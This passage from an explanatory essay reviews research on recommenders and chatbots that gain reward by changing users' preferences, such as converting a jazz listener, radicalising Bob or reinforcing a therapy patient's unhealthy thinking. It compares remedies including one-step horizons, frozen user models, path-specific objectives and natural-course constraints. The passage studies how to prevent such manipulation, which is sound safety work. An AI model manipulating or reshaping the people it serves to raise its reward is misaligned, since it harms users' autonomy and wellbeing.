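Even if we count the later Bob's view, the defence works only if satisfaction at different times can simply be added together. Suppose one listener's ratings of her nine evenings with an app rise from 1 to 9, one point at a time, while another gives the same ratings in reverse. Both total 45, but many people would say the first listener's evenings went better. Carroll and colleagues cite several philosophers who reject simple sums, including James Griffin, who criticised the "totting-up" model of well-being, and Connie Rosati, who discusses the idea that the story of a life contributes to its value. Temkin (2008), in *Aggregation Within Lives*, argues that principles opposed to simple addition sometimes apply within one person's life as well as between people.

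This objection also applies to all the alternatives that Carroll and colleagues compare with the real-time objective, because those use sums too. They think a designer can avoid the assumption by letting the agent keep a record of the whole history and giving it a single reward at the end.

The defence also depends on Bob's two selves using the same scale. Scoring everything by his initial preferences avoids this problem, since only one self's scores count. But the real-time total combines scores from both selves, and small changes in how we combine them can reverse the result. The table shows when influencing Bob gives a higher total than leaving him alone.

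| How the influenced Bob's marks count | When influence gives the higher total |
|---|---|
| At full value | From 3 steps |
| At half value | From 4 steps |
| At a tenth of their value | Never |
| Each self's marks rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | Never |

In the last row, each self's worst outcome counts as 0 and his best as 1. Leaving Bob alone then earns 1 at every step. Influencing him earns 0 at the first step and 1 at each step after that, so its total is always lower. This rescaling keeps each Bob's order of preference, but it isn't obviously right either, since it gives a mild preference the same weight as a desperate one.

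In *Choosing for changing selves I*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew describes a similar problem he faced when deciding whether to adopt a child. His present values might favour one choice and his values as a parent the other. He proposes treating a person as a collective of selves with different values. Carroll and colleagues explain that he would decide by a weighted average of what those selves want. They see this as progress but aren't sure how anyone would choose the weights, or whether plans would stay consistent if a person kept revising the weights. They also doubt that the weights can be separated from the preferences. For example, Bob's horror at being shown conspiracy theories may already reflect how little he values becoming a happy conspiracy theorist.

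A recommender that counts clicks also assigns weights, though its engineers may never have discussed them. A click from the jazz lover counts the same as a click from the pop fan she becomes. We could defend this as a kind of equality, like giving every citizen one vote, but the case for equal votes doesn't rest on everyone caring equally about the result. And unlike the person counting votes in an election, the app can change the voters, because it can decide how many sessions each version of the listener will be around for.

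### Selves that bid against each other

The two Bobs also have a reason to exaggerate their marks, which leads to the escalation mentioned earlier. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting, in which people misreport their preferences to get the result they want.

Suppose the system has ten steps with Bob. Leaving him alone earns 100 in total. Influencing him earns −100 at the first step and 900 over the other nine, for a total of 800. The natural Bob could prevent this by rating the first exposure at −801 instead of −100, which lowers the total to 99. The influenced Bob could respond by raising his rating of each later exposure from 100 to 101, which raises the total to 108. The natural Bob would then have to lower his rating to −810, and the influenced Bob would have to raise his to 102. Each can always reverse the result by changing his ratings again, so the ratings never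 settle.

Honest reporting would end the contest, but it is hard to know what would make a score of −100 honest. If the natural Bob lowered his score when the horizon was longer, we couldn't tell from his behaviour whether he was measuring the harm or trying to outweigh his other self's score.

A fixed range of marks would also stop the escalation. If both Bobs had to give marks between −100 and 100, and both exaggerated as much as possible, the system would earn 1,000 over ten steps by leaving him alone and 800 by influencing him. The natural Bob would be safe because the system can satisfy him completely by doing nothing. A fixed range doesn't protect the jazz listener, because clicks already have one and the app still gains by converting her.

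### The same numbers for a better cause

The best evidence for the real-time objective may be the example of Diana and her AI personal trainer, which uses the same numbers as Bob's. If the trainer were scored by the preferences Diana has when she is tired, it would leave her on the couch. The real-time objective gets her to exercise, and many people would be grateful for a friend who did the same. So the fact that the objective sometimes overrides what a person wants now, as in Bob's case, isn't enough to refute it.

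The objective deserves little credit for helping Diana, because it would recommend the nudges whatever their purpose. Carroll and colleagues imagine a system that might face either Diana's situation or Bob's. If the right course is to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, no rule based only on the rewards and on how preferences change can get both cases right, because these are identical in both. They don't claim to know that nudging Diana is right. She may have good reasons for wanting to be left in peace.

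The defender could say that the numbers must be incomplete. If Bob lost his friends because of conspiracy theories, for example, his later marks should be lower. Carroll and colleagues agree that the description is incomplete, but doubt that anyone could collect all the relevant information in practice. The influenced Bob also might sincerely not miss his friends, in which case losing them might not lower his marks.

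Asking people afterwards doesn't separate the two cases, because the energised Diana and the influenced Bob would both approve. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed a test for governments that steer people's choices, which is whether a nudge makes people better off "as judged by themselves". In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2022) examines this test and an objection from Sunstein and the philosopher L. A. Paul, that people may approve of a nudge only because it led to an experience that changed their values.

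According to Carroll and colleagues, Pettigrew's own test requires the person to approve both before and after, using values that give some weight to her other selves. Diana might pass if, even while tired, she cares about what her energised self wants. Bob presumably wouldn't pass. The test could therefore distinguish between Diana and Bob, but only with information about how much each cares about the person they might become, which a mark for the present moment needn't contain.

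### When every self would choose differently

So far, the objective has been used to resolve disagreements between a person's selves. Carroll and colleagues also describe a case in which the selves all prefer inaction but the objective still favours action. In this earlier example, each action by the agent adds 20 points to every mark the person gives at the next step, so inaction earns 25 instead of 5 and action earns 20 instead of 0.

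Over three steps, the real-time objective favours acting twice and then stopping, but each self can also score the plans by his own marks throughout:

| Scored by | Do nothing | Act twice, then stop |
|---|---|---|
| The original preferences | 15 | 5 |
| The altered preferences | 75 | 65 |
| Whichever preferences he has at each step | 15 | 45 |

Both selves think doing nothing is better by 10 points, but the real-time total favours acting by 30. With more steps, both selves lose more by their own standards, and the real-time total favours acting even more.

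The defender's one good reply is that the marks might measure how much the person enjoys each moment, and the altered state might simply be a better mood. An extra 20 points at every step might then be worth having, even if neither self gives the agent credit for it. Carroll and colleagues consider this and still side with the person. They argue that if the better mood mattered to him, his preferences should reflect that, and that the agent should respect his selves' judgement where they all agree. They also admit that their model doesn't let a person rate a change in his own preferences directly, so it may leave out what he thinks of the mood.

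The reply depends on what the marks measure, and for a recommender the marks are usually clicks. An app might make someone restless, so she taps more often on everything it shows her. Her taps would increase just as the marks do in the example, and nobody could tell from them whether she was enjoying herself more.

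## Which remedies remove the incentive, and what do they cost?

A recommender can learn to increase engagement by changing its users if it is rewarded for engagement and learns how today's recommendation affects the success of later ones. Kasirzadeh and Evans think this combination makes user tampering an inevitable risk. Most proposed remedies therefore either stop the system from planning ahead or stop rewarding it for clicks it gained by changing the person. All of them have drawbacks, because planning ahead and responding to how people change are also useful.

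### A horizon of one step

The simplest remedy is to reward the system only for the user's next response (a horizon of one). If a music app has a 40% chance of pleasing the jazz listener now with jazz and a 10% chance with other music, it plays jazz. The gain from changing her taste would come entirely in later sessions, which don't count toward its reward.

A short horizon doesn't block changes that increase engagement immediately, as clickbait does, or changes that happen as a side effect. In the circle simulation, the short-sighted recommender still moved users towards predictable tastes. A one-step system will also maintain a change that has already happened. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system starts, Carroll and colleagues find that it shows him another conspiracy theory at every step, because he now prefers that to inaction. It does this even though a single step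 of inaction would return him to his natural state.

The system also can't plan ahead for the user's benefit. It won't play an unfamiliar song today to find out whether she would like similar ones. The company can also lose a lot of engagement. In the circle simulation, the short-sighted recommender got 24% less engagement than the far-sighted one, and on YouTube, users spent more time per session with the system that planned ahead.

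Kasirzadeh and Evans suggest a way to keep some of the benefits of planning. A platform could combine several models, each representing a group with an interest in the recommendations, such as users, content creators, or society at large. Every model except the users' model could use reinforcement learning. The platform could still give engagement the most weight, but the part of the system that optimized for it wouldn't plan ahead.

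They offer this as a direction for research and haven't tested it. The other models might also gain from changing users. If a model representing a pop label earned reward whenever someone played the label's songs, it would benefit from turning jazz lovers into pop fans. The designers would have to choose rewards for the other models that don't create the same incentive.

### A fixed model of the user

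In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues propose another remedy, which lets the system plan ahead but changes its reward. Designers build a model of what the user likes, then freeze it. The system's reward is the engagement that the frozen model predicts for each recommendation, whatever the user actually does.

A frozen model of the jazz listener would give 0.4 for every jazz session and 0.1 for every pop session, even after she had become a pop fan. Over ten sessions, playing her pop to convert her would score 1.0, compared with 4.0 for playing her jazz, and the gap would grow with more sessions.

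Kasirzadeh and Evans came to this remedy by asking whether solutions to reward-function tampering would also work for recommenders. They conclude that most would not. Three of the published solutions aim to remove an agent's reason to tamper with its own picture of the reward function, and all three rely on a condition called *uninformativity*. The true hidden settings at one step must have no effect on the state of the environment at the next, so the causal diagram can't contain the arrow

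$$\theta_t \to S_{t+1}.$$

This is reasonable in the grid world with diamonds and rocks, because what the designers want doesn't move the rocks. But a user's interests affect the clicks a recommender records, so to meet the condition, designers would have to remove every measure of past success from the record. The program then couldn't learn, because it couldn't connect its recommendations with their results.

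The frozen model avoids this problem because its predictions determine the reward. The user's real interests can still affect the record without giving the system a reason to change them.

But the model goes out of date. Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine a user who develops an interest in politics on her own and starts clicking on the few political articles she receives. A system that relied on the old model would keep showing her very few. If the designers updated the model from her recent clicks, it would reflect her new interest, but the system could again gain by creating interests that the next update would record. Kasirzadeh and Evans don't know how to simulate the natural development of someone's preferences without making the model depend on her actual behaviour.

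Carroll and colleagues describe a more serious version of this problem with a therapy chatbot. Suppose its reward comes from a model of a user who currently endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot may encourage those patterns even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Retraining the user model every few months might not help, because by then the chatbot could have kept him from questioning the patterns, and he would sincerely ask it to keep encouraging them.

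### Keeping preferences on their natural course

Carroll and colleagues propose keeping the real-time reward objective but restricting which policies the system may use. It must choose the policy with the highest expected total from those that satisfy

$$P(\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{H-1}\mid\pi)=P(\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{H-1}\mid\pi_{\text{noop}}).$$

This is the condition for an influence incentive with the inequality replaced by an equality. If the jazz listener would have a 10% chance of becoming a pop fan this year without the app, she must have the same chance with it. The app can't play her enough pop to raise the chance to 20%, or enough jazz to lower it to 5%. If she becomes a pop fan, the app can start playing pop immediately, which an app with a frozen model couldn't do. The constraint also rules out accidental influence, since it applies to any change in the probabilities, whether or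 not the system gains from it.

The constraint is very strict, however. Almost any music someone hears could affect her taste slightly, so an app that obeyed it exactly might have to play nothing. Designers could allow small deviations, but they would then have to decide how much influence was acceptable.

The table shows what an optimal system does in four of the examples Carroll and colleagues analyse, if each person starts in their original state.

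| What the system maximises | Bob | Derek | Clickbait or news | Diana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Makes him a conspiracy theorist | Leaves him alone | News until the last step | Nudges her to exercise |
| Reward at the current step only | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Clickbait until the user is disillusioned | Leaves her on the couch |
| Reward by initial preferences | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Clickbait | Leaves her on the couch |
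| Real-time reward under the constraint | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | News | Leaves her on the couch |

The constrained system avoids all the bad outcomes in the table, but only by doing nothing, which in the clickbait example means showing ordinary news. It would also never help Diana, and it would rule out a good teacher.

The clickbait column shows a drawback of scoring everything by a person's initial preferences. The user trusts the headlines at the start, so those preferences give clickbait a high score every time. She becomes disillusioned and gets less from everything she sees afterwards, but that loss doesn't affect the system's reward. Ignoring changes in the user therefore removes both the reward for making her easier to please and the penalty for making her harder to please. Carroll and colleagues find the same result when each step is scored by the preferences she would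 have had without the system.

### Ignoring reward gained through the user

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, offer a more selective remedy. They divide the environment into an ordinary part, S, and a *delicate* part, Z, which the agent should not use as a means to an end. They call something delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm through deliberate interference. They think a user's preferences fit this description. For example, it might be unethical to rank people's political views, and even if a ranking were possible, we might not trust a system's designers to write it.

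An ordinary agent gets credit for everything that follows from its action. Under a *path-specific objective*, it gets credit only for effects that don't pass through Z. In the recommender's causal diagram, the route from a recommendation to an immediate click still counts, but the route through the user's changed interests doesn't. The agent compares possible actions by calculating

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,U_{\pi,\,a,\,Z_{\bar a}}\big],$$

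where U is total reward, a is the action under consideration and π is the policy the agent expects to follow afterwards. The last subscript makes the difference. It means that the agent calculates the reward as if Z had developed the way it would after some default action $\bar a$, even though the agent is considering a.

Suppose the music app's default action is to play jazz. To score playing pop, the app counts the 10% chance of pleasing the listener now, but evaluates later sessions as if she had just heard jazz and still loved it. Playing pop therefore loses 0.3 in the current session and gains nothing later.

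Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the idea with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent would have to push him into the river. An ordinary agent pushes him in and earns 10. If the person's position is treated as delicate, the agent evaluates the short path as though he were still standing in the way, so it takes the long path and earns 1. The remedy is meant to lower the score here, because the reward leaves out the harm to the person. Rescoring the same behavior with a penalty of 11 for pushing him would give the ordinary agent −1 and the other agent 1.

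If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short path, because it can respond to where he is even though it has no incentive to move him. Similarly, if the listener's friends introduced her to pop, the app could start its next calculation from her new taste and play more pop. Farquhar and colleagues treat a frozen preference model as a special case of their method, in which the agent assumes that Z stays fixed. More generally, the designers can predict how Z would develop under a default policy they trust, or use a rule for how it normally changes.

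The designers must also decide what belongs in Z. If they include the user's trust in headlines, the system has no incentive to preserve it, and the clickbait problem returns. If they leave trust in the ordinary part of the environment, the system can still gain by earning it. Farquhar and colleagues call such choices complicated ethical decisions.

### The simulated recommender and stability

Farquhar and colleagues tested path-specific objectives in Krueger and colleagues' news simulation, where population-based training had led short-sighted recommenders to change their audiences. They treated users' interests as delicate, but not their loyalty, because they assumed that winning loyalty through good service is acceptable.

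The researchers changed the score that decides which recommenders to copy. The original score measured how accurately a recommender predicted clicks. The new one measured how accurately it would have predicted them if users' interests had followed a baseline course, so a recommender gained no advantage by making its audience more predictable. They tried three baselines. One kept interests as they were at the start, another simulated how they would develop under random recommendations, and the last assumed each type of user gradually became more interested in its favourite topic.

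Over 100 repetitions, all three baselines slowed the change in users' interests by similar amounts, though random recommendations slowed it slightly more than the other two. Accuracy didn't fall meaningfully, and loyalty changed about as much as before, as the researchers intended. Training took less than 15% longer. Context swapping slowed the change in interests at first but led to more of it in the end.

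Users' interests still changed under every baseline. Users in this simulation become more interested in whatever they see, so good recommendations reinforce their interests even when the recommender has no incentive to do so. Random recommendations also changed users' interests somewhat.

The method therefore makes a system safe only if the delicate part of the environment is *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare a stable part to a puzzle box that comes apart easily if someone presses the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. They also compare it to a program that makes people type out a command before it deletes their work, which prevents accidents but not sabotage. The delicate part has to withstand accidents because a path-specific objective removes only the motive for sabotage.

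Whether people's preferences are stable in this sense is an empirical question. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political views may be fairly stable, because most people can think critically and already face influences from many directions. But they also imagine a user who is most interested in content that would radicalise her. A recommender might radicalise her just by choosing what she was most likely to click on. One harmful example is enough to show that a system is unstable, but it is hard to prove that a system is stable.

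Carroll and colleagues are more doubtful. Many real settings don't seem stable to them, and they cite this simulation as evidence. The simulation is weak evidence about real people, because Krueger and colleagues built it so that interests would change. But it shows that removing an agent's incentive to change people can leave much of the change in place.

Training may also be harder on a real platform. The researchers could read users' interests directly and calculate how they would have developed under other recommendations, but a company would have to estimate both. Farquhar and colleagues point out that, beyond a single step, experiments alone can't identify these path-specific effects. For example, the app can play the listener a pop song and observe what follows, but it can't also give her the taste she would have had if it had played jazz.

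### Asking for a more considered judgement

Designers could replace clicks with a better measure of what people want instead of restricting the system. For example, they could ask users at the end of the month whether they are glad they saw what they did. Someone who clicked on a misleading headline could then say that she regretted it.

But people judging in hindsight use whatever preferences they have by then. Carroll and colleagues call this the *final reward* objective and think it gives a system even more freedom to influence people than real-time reward does. Turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist would be worthwhile after a single step, because the new Bob would rate the exposure 100 in hindsight, while the old Bob would rate inaction only 10. Converting the jazz listener would also become worthwhile sooner. Her five pop sessions score 0.5 if she rates each one at the time but 4.5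 if she rates them afterwards as a pop fan, compared with 2.0 for five jazz sessions. Training a chatbot on one rating at the end of each conversation would create a similar incentive.

Users can also state their wishes as they go along, as in Shirali's model, where an extra click signals disinterest. But that model doesn't show whether such a signal would protect someone whose interests the algorithm could change.

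For chatbots, developers can rely on broader standards than users' ratings, which Sharma and colleagues tested, or remove bad examples from the training data, which Williams and colleagues tested. Neither approach fully solved the problem.

Carroll and colleagues propose a stricter test. A policy is *unambiguously desirable* if every self the person could become, judging the whole course of events by its own preferences, would rate the policy at least as highly as inaction. The system must choose a policy that passes this test, and it can't choose one if another passing policy would be better for some self and worse for none. Neither rule requires comparing the strength of one self's preferences with another's. In their example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The stuck Taylor, the cook and the teacher disagree about which career is best, but all agree that staying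 stuck is worst, so the system may encourage either career.

This test protects Bob, whose original self objects to the conspiracy theories. It also stops the trainer from nudging Diana, because her tired self objects. Inaction always passes the test, and it may be the only policy that passes when a person's possible selves disagree strongly.

The test can also allow influence that seems wrong. It permits the assistant to frighten Charlie into aiming for more water, because he would then drink two units a day instead of one. That is an improvement by any of his possible targets. He would rate his situation lower than before, but the test never compares ratings from different selves. Carroll and colleagues find it hard to say whether this outcome is acceptable.

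### What would have happened without the system?

Several of these remedies require designers to know how a person would have changed without the system. The constraint and the penalty in the circle simulation both compare her preferences with their natural course. A path-specific objective also needs a default course, and the test for unambiguous desirability uses inaction as its baseline.

Any baseline for a recommender involves a choice. Even random recommendations changed what users wanted in both the circle simulation and the news simulation, so a designer who used a random feed as the baseline would be counting its effects as natural. A chronological feed would have different effects, and so would no feed at all.

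A company could estimate the natural course by keeping some people off its algorithm. This might be enough for the constraint, which requires only the probability of each change, not a prediction for any particular listener. But existing users would still be affected by their past exposure to the algorithm, as the experiment on X suggested. New users would make a better comparison, though many of their friends would still get recommendations from the algorithm.

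Estimating the natural course from past records is also difficult. In the circle simulation, the neural network greatly overestimated how well the unpenalised far-sighted recommender served users' natural preferences.

Even with a perfect estimate of the natural course, designers wouldn't know whether that course was good. Someone might be drifting towards conspiracy theories because of his friends, and the constraint would require the system to leave his chances of becoming a conspiracy theorist unchanged. The constraint would also make a therapy chatbot useless, because the chatbot would have to leave every patient's state of mind on its natural course. Carroll and colleagues point out that changing people may be the main reason to build therapy chatbots and educational assistants.

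Carroll and colleagues recommend more caution about influence in settings where inaction is especially hard to define. They also say that designers should consider whether to build a system at all if no action it could take would be acceptable to all of a person's possible selves.
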